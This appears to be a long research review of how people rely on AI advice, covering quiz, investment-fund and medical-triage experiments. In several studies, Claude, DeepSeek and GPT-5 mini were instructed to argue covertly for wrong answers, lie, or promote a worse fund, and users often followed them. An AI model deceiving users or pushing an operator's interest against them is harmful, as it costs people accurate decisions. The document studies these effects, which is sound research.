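Few people would consult an adviser who was wrong half the time. If p is the share of advice that is correct, the expected change in accuracy, in percentage points, is:

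with Claude: 12.2p − 15.1(1 − p) = 27.3p − 15.1

with a human: 7.8p − 7.8(1 − p) = 15.6p − 7.8

The gains from the two advisers are equal when 11.7p = 7.3, where p is the share of the time each adviser is right. This gives p ≈ 0.62. If both advisers are right more than about 62% of the time, people gain more from Claude. Between about 55% and 62%, Claude still helps, but less than the human does. Below 55%, Claude makes people less accurate than they would be alone. At 90%, the gain is 9.5 points with Claude and 6.2 with a human.

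Given the sampling errors in the four effects, this threshold could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 85%. Without the forecasts, the effects were about +14 and −19 points for Claude and +8 and −9 for humans, and the threshold is still about 62%.

The calculation assumes that the two advisers are equally accurate, but the same formulas work when they are not. A human adviser who was always right would raise accuracy by 7.8 points. Claude would raise it as much by being right only 84% of the time, because people followed its advice more readily. By this calculation, relying too little on good human advice can lower accuracy as much as an AI's mistakes do.

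### Confidence rose more than accuracy

Quiz takers rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 66.5 for people alone, 75.3 for people with a human adviser and 78.9 for people with Claude. Compared with their accuracy over the whole quiz, people with Claude were overconfident by about 10 points and people with a human adviser by about 5, while people alone were underconfident by about 4.

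The differences in average confidence between groups are more trustworthy than the averages themselves. With two options, a pure guess has a 50% chance of being right, but some people may have rated their confidence in a guess near zero, which would lower every average. Talking to Claude raised confidence by about 12 points without making people more accurate overall. Part of that rise may come from spending longer on each question, since people working alone could move on after 20 seconds. Confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and about equally well with either kind of adviser.

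### Why the AI persuaded more

A second experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether the result was specific to Claude. They recruited 559 people on the same payment terms; 374 took the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 185 took it alone. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. People with DeepSeek reported an average confidence of 78.7, almost the same as people with Claude, while those who worked alone averaged 68.8.

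On the factual questions used in both experiments, people chose the answer DeepSeek argued for 62.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% for Claude and 59.3% for human advisers. When the adviser argued for the incorrect answer, the rates were 34.7% for DeepSeek, 40.0% for Claude and 28.2% for humans. Overall, DeepSeek was significantly less persuasive than Claude and slightly more persuasive than the human advisers. The comparison with humans is less certain because the second experiment had no human advisers, so the figures for humans come from the first.

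Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human advisers, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The human advisers' success stayed level, while DeepSeek's declined much as Claude's did on the factual questions. Quiz takers received no feedback, but they may have noticed the models arguing for answers they knew were wrong. They may also have tired of the models' style. The researchers used a newer Claude model to count the kinds of repetitive phrasing in each chat, and it found an average of 5.3 in Claude's chats, 5.7 in DeepSeek's and 3.1 in the human advisers'.

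Believing that the adviser was an AI does not seem to have had much effect on whether people followed its advice. About 91% of the people who talked to Claude recognized it as an AI, but so did 51% of those who talked to a human think they had an AI. This second group followed the human's advice about as often as those who correctly guessed they had a human. People therefore showed no clear sign of algorithm aversion or appreciation, though with only 318 people in this comparison, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

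Claude wrote nearly six times as much as the human advisers. Its messages averaged 29 words to their 13, and it sent about two and a half times as many. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that Claude's more complex language may have signalled expertise, but both kinds of message scored at a primary-school level on standard readability formulas.

The researchers also counted words that express certainty or doubt. Human advisers used about 40% more hedges, such as "perhaps" and "probably", while the models used more "maximizers", such as "absolutely" and "totally". In a statistical analysis, maximizers helped explain the AI's advantage. This fits older evidence that people trust confident speakers, but the researchers did not randomly vary the wording, so something else that goes with emphatic language could be responsible.

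A larger project casts doubt on the maximizer explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people and AI models argued for positions on British policy. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had weeks of notice, paid preparation time and a top prize of £1,000. These incentives also address the worry that a £10 bonus was too small to bring out people's best. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both much newer than the quiz's models. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did. Yet the AI models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for maximizers did not reduce the models' lead.

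The amount of information explained the lead better. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write replies of about 55 words at human speed, and it was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching (an estimated difference of zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points). Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted most of the variation in persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and how much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

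These were political opinions, which people can support with many facts, whereas a quiz question may need only one. The limit on the AI also changed both the length and speed of its replies. Still, the quiz fits the same pattern, because Claude wrote far more than the human advisers.

### Advice from someone who has to take a side

The main limitation of the quiz is that the advisers never gave their honest best answer, so the results measure how people respond to an advocate. Claude was instructed to hide which side it was on, always claim to be guiding its partner towards the correct answer, and leave out disclaimers. Its instructions also permitted lying because the partner had agreed to play.

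An honest Claude 3.5 Sonnet would almost certainly have answered nearly all the factual questions correctly, as would any leading model since. Even on the forecasts, an adviser who assumed that the recent trend would continue would have been right on 14 of the 18 questions in the pool, or 78%. Both accuracy rates are above the 62% threshold, so in ordinary use people would probably have gained more from the AI than from an equally accurate human adviser. The AI would also often be more accurate than the human, because a human adviser without the answer sheet would not know many of the answers.

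The harm from an honest model's occasional mistakes is harder to estimate. Incorrect advice was equally common on easy and hard quiz questions, but real mistakes are more common on hard ones. Users are easier to mislead on hard questions, but they also get fewer of them right without advice, so their accuracy has less room to fall. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out the 12 easiest questions, Claude's incorrect advice succeeded 50% of the time instead of 46%, but lowered accuracy by 10.9 points instead of 15.1. An honest model might also express doubt, which Claude had no reason to do here.

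Instructions to argue for an assigned answer may have affected people and models differently, since some people argue less well for answers they don't believe. Jones and colleagues found that people followed GPT-5 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, but their experiment has the same weakness because it also assigned sides.

The results for incorrect advice apply most directly to chatbots whose operators have a stake in the user's decision, such as a chatbot told to promote a worse investment fund. Users of such a chatbot can't assume that its advice is right 62% of the time, even if the underlying model could give the right answer.

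## Investment choices advised by AI or by people

Investment advice is usually hard to judge as right or wrong, because a risky fund may suit one saver and not another, and a poor choice can still make money if the market rises. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided both problems by offering people two funds, one of which was certain to pay less. A chatbot or a paid human adviser then promoted one of the funds.

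### A choice with one right answer

Participants set up a savings plan that ran for six periods. In each period they received 100 units of experimental money (400 units were worth £1). They decided once how much of this to invest every period, with a minimum of 15 units. The money went into a fund that tracked a fictional share index, which had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10% in each period. Whatever they held back earned no interest.

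Only after fixing their contribution did participants see the exact fees of the two providers, whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each contribution but only 3% of the final value. If x is the contribution and G is what one unit per period grows to by the end, the payouts are:

Provider A: 0.91 × (x − 2) × G

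Provider B: 0.97 × (x − 6) × G

G is the same for both funds, so it doesn't affect which one pays more. The payouts are equal when 0.06x = 4, or x ≈ 66.7. A pays more for contributions below that amount, and B pays more for contributions above it. For example, a contribution of 40 pays 34.58 × G with A and 32.98 × G with B, whether the index rises in all six periods or falls in all six.

Economists call an option dominated if another option is better whatever happens. A dominated fund gives a clean test of over-reliance because neither a taste for risk nor a hunch about the market can justify buying it. It also avoids the weakness of the experiment on Nvidia's share price, where researchers had to wait for the market to show who was right. Participants fixed their contributions before receiving advice, so an adviser could not change which fund was better for them.

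The main drawback is that mistakes cost participants little. They received a fixed £2.50 for taking part, and with average growth, choosing the worse fund cost them at most 9p. People might check advice more carefully when their own savings are at stake.

### What the advisers did to people's choices

The experiment ran in April and May 2026 with 2,300 investors. Of these, 300 got no advice, 600 used a neutrally presented chatbot, 600 used the same chatbot presented as their bank's, and 600 were advised by another participant. Another 200 had advisers who reported working in finance. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini, a fast OpenAI model that is well behind today's best. A random draw decided which provider each adviser promoted, and human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that provider.

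| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Finance professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised correct choices by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut them by 29 when it promoted the worse one. Lay advisers raised them by 16 points and cut them by 15.

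By the same comparison with people who had no advice, the neutral chatbot's good advice corrected about 65% of the choices that would otherwise have been wrong, and its bad advice made wrong about 46% of those that would otherwise have been right. For lay advisers, the figures were 45% and 23%. All four figures are higher than those from the quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably because quiz takers already knew many of the answers, while few people can compare two kinds of fee in their heads.

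By the same arithmetic as for the quiz, the chatbot improves choices if it promotes the better fund more than about 55% of the time. It improves them more than an equally accurate lay adviser does if that share is above about 67%. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini 1,000 times which provider was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time, well above both thresholds, so the harm came from the instruction to promote the worse fund.

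The evidence that AI influences people more than professionals do is weaker. The two chatbots combined beat the professionals by 6.4 points when promoting the better fund, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and by 3.6 points when promoting the worse fund, which could easily be chance. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because there were few professionals to recruit.

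The groups also took part on different days and differed somewhat in makeup. For instance, 38% of the people without advice came from Africa, compared with 16% of those with a lay adviser. Adjusting for such differences changed the main estimates only slightly.

### Who followed the bad advice

Provider A was better for people who contributed 66 units or less, and these people gained the most from good advice. The table separates them from people who contributed more.

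| Adviser and fund promoted | Chose the better fund, contributing 66 or less | Chose the better fund, contributing 67 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 28.1% | 87.7% |
| Neutral chatbot, better fund | 74.4% | 95.0% |
| Lay human, better fund | 66.4% | 91.7% |
| Neutral chatbot, worse fund | 15.8% | 48.4% |
| Lay human, worse fund | 23.3% | 70.5% |

On their own, the smaller contributors did much worse than chance. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people look only for the lowest management fee, the percentage taken at the end. People who do this always choose Provider B, which was wrong for the smaller contributors but right for the larger ones.

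The larger contributors also scored higher on financial literacy, yet more than half of them chose the worse fund after the chatbot promoted it. University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) presents this as evidence that AI can mislead financially capable people. But if many of them had relied on the management fee alone, they were right before the chatbot's advice without knowing why. The chatbot could then have persuaded them easily by truthfully pointing out that the worse fund had the lower charge on each contribution.

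Telling people about a conflict of interest did not protect them. Users of the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which provider they chose. They followed the chatbot as often as users of the neutral one, who had no such warning. However, the warning was vague because it left out which choice earned the bonus. Greubel and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026), in which labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's success in promoting them.

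Users had only a slight sense of when the advice was bad. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice was 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

The reason the chatbot was more persuasive than lay advisers is less clear. Its instructions limited it to three short sentences per reply, and investors sent it about as many messages as they sent human advisers, most often one. It mentioned fees in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for human advisers, but differences in the arguments used did not explain its lead. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation's persuasiveness from 1 to 9. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, and adjusting for these ratings removed most of the gap. But explaining the chatbot's success by its persuasiveness is close to circular. The judge was also the same model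 as the chatbot, though ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

### Preferring a human and following the AI

Few investors say they want advice from chatbots, which is surprising if chatbots influence them this much. In early 2026, the bank HSBC commissioned a survey of 9,993 people with at least $100,000 to invest. According to The Next Web's *AI loses out to human wealth managers when the money actually moves*, 62% named human professionals as their main source of investment ideas, and only 12% named AI as the biggest influence on their decisions. HSBC employs such professionals, so it has an interest in the result. Surveys also record what people believe influences them, which may differ from what actually does.

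Experiments that measure both which adviser people prefer and whose advice they follow often find a gap between the two. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) ran three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional and were paid according to their decisions. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional.

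In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso (2023), working with Andreas Kappes at City, University of London, had people decide how much to invest, see advice from an AI or a human, and decide again. Musso measured the advice's influence by the weight of advice. The first study had 138 people and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 people and 26 rounds. People in the first study slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 56.8 on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI) to 100 (a strong preference for a human). But they gave both kinds of advice about the same weight, 0.43 on average. Only those with strong preferences gave noticeably more weight to the adviser they preferred. The second study had the same results.

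Other experiments seem to contradict these. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) concludes that investors prefer human expertise for stock market predictions. In the main experiment, Verdickt and Francesco Stradi asked 1,800 American investors what return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year. The investors then read a forecast of 5% and could revise their answer. The forecasts differed only in their stated source, which was Goldman Sachs analysts, the same analysts using AI, or an AI model alone. Investors moved less towards the forecast when the analysts had used AI, and found forecasts involving AI less credible.

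The table compares the four sets of results.

| Experiments | Measure of influence | Influence of AI compared with humans | Attitude to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | How often people followed a recommendation | Greater | Most chose the human adviser |
| Musso | Weight of advice on an investment | About equal | Slight preference for humans |
| Verdickt and Stradi | Change in expected market return | Smaller when analysts used AI | AI forecasts less credible |
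| Greubel and colleagues | Choice of the promoted fund | Greater than lay advisers | Not measured before the advice |

The studies find similar attitudes but differ in how far those attitudes affect behaviour. Much of that difference probably depends on whether the AI wrote its own advice. Merkle's participants read recommendations that ChatGPT had produced, and in the fund experiment the chatbot generated its own arguments. A well-explained recommendation from a model can persuade even people who dislike the source. In Verdickt and Stradi's experiment the wording was fixed, so the forecasts differed only in whether they mentioned AI. In another of their experiments, 600 people read the forecast before learning who had made it, and its credibility fell when they learned that AI was involved.

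*Do consumers trust AI-generated advice?* (Dew, 2024) reports that researchers concluded a forecast's content influences investors more than its source does.

Timing also matters, because people who choose an adviser in advance have to guess how good the advice will be. Merkle suggests that many are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. ChatGPT's advantage shrank when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way. Similarly, in the forecasting experiments, people abandoned a statistical model after seeing its errors. But short-term results are an even worse guide to the quality of advice in investing, where a sound recommendation can easily lose money for a while.

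A preference also compares two advisers with each other, whereas the weight that advice deserves depends on how the adviser compares with the person receiving it. Suppose the errors have an SD of 20 for an investor's own estimates, 10 for a human adviser's and 11 for an AI's. The investor should choose the human every time. But by the weighting rule given earlier, the human's advice deserves a weight of 0.80 and the AI's 0.77, a difference that most experiments would be too small to detect. An investor can therefore consistently prefer the human and still be right to follow both advisers almost equally.

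Other studies fit this account. Greubel and colleagues cite a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2026), in which bank customers were more willing to follow AI-generated investment advice when a human adviser was also involved. In both this experiment and Verdickt and Stradi's study of analysts who used AI, people responded better to advice with more human and less AI involvement, though the two findings can look like opposites. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 301 people imagined investing $10,000 and were more willing to take a fund recommendation from a romantic partner than from an AI. No money was at stake, so this is closer to a stated preference than to influence.

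Younger investors are more open about relying on AI. In July 2026, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, according to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 38% would be happy to make an investment decision based on AI output alone, although 73% knew that it could be inaccurate. It also reports that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

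### How good the models' advice is

Being easily swayed by AI advice is a problem only if the advice is worse than people assume. The fund experiment shows that even a small model can compare fees correctly when it has all the figures. Predicting returns is much harder, and older models did it badly.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o the past 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by their expected return in the next week. They repeated this for 1,283 groups of stocks from an online contest. GPT-4o put the most weight on the latest returns and ranked recent winners higher. Stocks that have just risen tend to fall back slightly over such short periods, so its rankings were negatively related to the actual returns in the next week.

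Giving any weight to such a ranking is over-reliance. Users might not notice the mistake, because people make it too. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with those of the contest's human players, so a user who likes last week's winners may take a similar ranking from the model as confirmation.

The researchers then tested how well GPT-4o estimated the uncertainty of its forecasts. They chose 500 random cases from 1926 to 2023, each one stock in one month, and gave the model the stock's monthly returns for the previous ten years. They asked it to forecast the next month's return and give a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. The range contained the actual return only 69% of the time. A range made by simply cutting off the highest and lowest tenths of the past returns would have contained it 78% of the time.

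GPT-4o underestimated how often a stock makes a very large gain. Returns should have beaten its high figure 10% of the time but did so 19% of the time, while they fell below its low figure 11% of the time. Yet its central forecasts were too optimistic, averaging 2.0% a month when actual returns averaged 1.1%. Compounded over a year, those averages come to about 27% and 14%.

Better instructions only slightly reduced GPT-4o's tendency to project past returns forward. The best prompt, which had the model reflect on research into this bias and then rewrite the question, reduced it by about 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar tendency when forecasting the whole market. All three models are now old. The best AI forecasters of 2026 are about as accurate as professionals on general questions, but that does not show they can pick next week's best stock, which few professionals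 can do reliably. A current chatbot that can run code could at least calculate the simple historical range that beat GPT-4o's own range.

Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4o was still better calibrated than people in some respects, and in particular that it avoided the extremely narrow ranges that chief financial officers have given in surveys. An investor who finds the model's range too narrow therefore might not do better by asking an expert.

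Most savers need a suitable mix of investments more than a stock tip. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison of 190 professional advisers with nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Each adviser and model recommended one of seven portfolios to each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the professionals and adjusted less to differences between clients. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility.

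With the most cautious model set-up, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average professional's recommendation. This 18% shortfall comes from annual growth of about 3.2% instead of 4.3%, a difference close to what a human adviser typically charges. After an annual fee of 1%, the professional's client would have £190,300, only £1,200 more than the AI user. With any fee above 1.03%, the AI user would have more money.

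This comparison uses the most cautious AI. Some newer models recommended more risk than the professionals did, and one set-up of GPT-5.2 closely matched the professionals' overall spread of recommendations. If its portfolios earned the same returns as the professionals', an investor who used it for free would have about £40,000 more after 20 years than one who paid an adviser 1% a year. Even with a matching spread, individual clients could still have received unsuitable portfolios. The professionals also tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients, so they are an imperfect standard.

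These recommendations, unlike the choice between two funds, have no single right answer, so it is harder to say when following one is over-reliance. One test is whether the advice responds to the client's circumstances. Greubel and colleagues cite Ross and Lo (2026), who found that models may rely too heavily on a client's stated risk tolerance and give little weight to other relevant facts. They also cite Choukhmane and colleagues (2026), who found that following models' advice could bring households closer to standard recommendations for saving and investing over a lifetime. The benefit depended partly on the questions people asked.

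A user with a mistaken belief may not ask the right question, and an ordinary chatbot may not correct the belief. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes experiments on financial misconceptions in which a standard chatbot helped about as much as asking people to pause and think again. One likely reason is that such models tend to agree with their users. A chatbot the researchers designed to correct misconceptions did so, and the effect lasted.

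## Medical decisions by people using chatbots

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026 and found that a quarter of American adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. The chatbot in the fund experiment had all the figures it needed, but a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. If the patient leaves out the important one, the chatbot may give advice that is sensible for the symptoms described but wrong for the patient's condition.

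### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people with this task. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK each worked through one or two of ten written scenarios as if they were the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose between self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions behind their choice.

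Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain it. A participant's list counted as correct if at least one condition on it matched the doctors' list.

Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The trial therefore compares chatbots with web searches rather than with no help. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

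The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how the models did alone and how people did. The control group's 47% comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
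| People using these models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

People using a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing where to go for care. Across all four groups, 43.0% of choices about where to go were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

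The models could have helped users more with identifying a relevant condition than with choosing a course of action. On their own, the models almost always identified a relevant condition, so users could have more than doubled their score on that task by repeating the models' answers. But the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average, so users who always followed their advice would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

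### Where the accuracy went

When people described the scenarios in their own words, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average was about 26 points lower than when the models were given the full text. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower, so more accuracy was lost after the models made a good suggestion than before.

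Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

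Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what people do with advice once they have it, so neither term covers a user who leaves out a detail when describing symptoms. The chatbot may have given good advice for the symptoms the user reported. The remedy is for the chatbot to ask better questions, because more scepticism from the user would not supply the missing detail.

Sometimes the user and the model were both at fault. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a sign of bleeding around the brain. But the symptoms both people described can also mean meningitis, so GPT-4o should not have told the first person to lie down, and following that advice would be over-reliance.

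The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at telling which suggestions to keep. Participants could under-rely on a model by dropping a correct suggestion and over-rely on it by keeping a wrong one, both in a single answer.

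Some of the loss at this stage comes from the scoring, which didn't penalize wrong conditions. Longer lists therefore had more chances of a match, and participants listed fewer conditions than the models did. The trial also can't measure how often people over-relied on the chatbot, because participants didn't record an answer before talking to it.

Participants who used GPT-4o chose the right course of action no more often than the control group and named a relevant condition less often. They were still significantly more likely to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

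### What newer models change

All three models are now far behind the best models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared newer models with physicians on 150 primary-care cases. On choice of initial treatment, Anthropic's Opus scored 86.6 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT 73.2, Google's Gemini 62.9 and the physicians 61.2. Reviewers rated 20.7% of the physicians' answers poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% of Opus's.

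Better medical knowledge may improve chatbots' advice on where to seek care, which the older models often got wrong. It can do little to help them name conditions, since the models in the Oxford trial already scored about 95% on that task when tested without users. Any large gain in naming conditions has to come from better conversations between users and chatbots.

The best evidence that a better conversation helps comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information with follow-up questions or a minimum number of exchanges. The researchers compared the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses with those that some users had received from a healthcare provider. The four versions that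 drew out more information were on average 27.6% more accurate.

The two versions that asked doctors' standard questions had the right diagnosis among their five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that was not significant. Three physicians who read a sample of the conversations, but couldn't question the patients, made less accurate lists of diagnoses than the chatbot did.

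Follow-up questions address only the details that patients leave out. Breda and colleagues graded the chatbot's diagnoses but not what users concluded from them or did next, so users may still have dropped the right suggestion as often as people did in the Oxford trial. Simulated users cannot replace real ones in testing this. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its scores across scenarios were unrelated to theirs.

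Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a trial that can measure reliance more directly. The trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. The researchers compare participants' answers after using a chatbot with their first guesses and with the answers of people who used a search engine.

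Chatbots designed for health questions can also give poor advice about urgency. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which is meant in part to advise people how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. *CARE-Bench* (2026), another test of such advice, reports that in their study ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of the test's questions contributed to these rates. No patients took part, so the rates measure the quality of the advice, not whether anyone would follow it.

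False reassurance from a chatbot can do much more harm than a false alarm. Someone who goes to hospital unnecessarily usually loses a few hours and some money, while someone who stays at home with a blood clot in the lung may die. It therefore makes sense to follow a chatbot's warning more readily than its reassurance, even if the two are equally likely to be right. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, reports a lawsuit in which a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of such a clot.

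### Telling good medical answers from bad ones

The Oxford participants had to choose among several suggestions. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) gave people the simpler task of judging one short answer at a time. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where patients ask physicians questions, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then rated whether each AI answer was accurate, using "yes", "maybe" or "no". By their ratings, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low.

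The researchers selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' replies. They recruited 100 people for each of three experiments and showed each person ten questions with one answer each. In the first experiment, the researchers kept 98 participants, who guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Their guesses were close to chance: they were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones. Yet their average confidence was close to 4 on a five-point scale, whether they had guessed right or wrong.

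In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without being told their source. They answered yes or no on validity and rated the other qualities from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfactory | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

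People rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers on the first three measures, and the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three kinds of answer. It was only 0.15 points lower for low-accuracy AI answers than for high-accuracy ones, so people had little sense of which answers were unsafe to act on.

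In the third experiment, researchers told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. The label mostly made little difference, but people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them than when they saw either of the other labels. A doctor's label had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy AI answers, which were dangerous because people already trusted them without any label.

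The study's title claims more than its categories support. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes" counted as low accuracy, so following a low-accuracy answer was not always a mistake. The physicians who sorted the answers also appear to have known that an AI wrote them. Six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Equal trust in a doctor and an AI is less alarming if the doctors' answers were no more accurate. Shekar and colleagues also treat willingness to seek medical attention after a poor answer as a possible harm, but seeing a doctor may be the best response to a poor answer.

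The study used GPT-3, which is now obsolete, and none of its participants were asking about their own health. A small test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar result with later models. Ten lay people rated medical answers from all the models favourably, with little difference between models. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate. With Gemini, they put more trust in the more accurate answers. Both patterns are tentative because there were only ten raters.

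### Physicians given wrong advice

Physicians know far more medicine than the participants in these studies, so they should find it easier to spot a bad suggestion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial, run in Pakistan in mid-2025, of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

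NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes two groups of physicians who were offered AI suggestions, with errors planted in one group's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted them. The group with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

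These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion because half the suggestions in the group with errors were sound. If that group did as well as the other group on the sound half, its first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with errors. Expertise and training therefore gave partial protection. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the benefit of GPT-4o's ordinary advice would have outweighed the harm from its mistakes.

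Experience seems to reduce over-reliance on wrong AI advice but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and each suggestion was only a category, without the explanation a chatbot gives.

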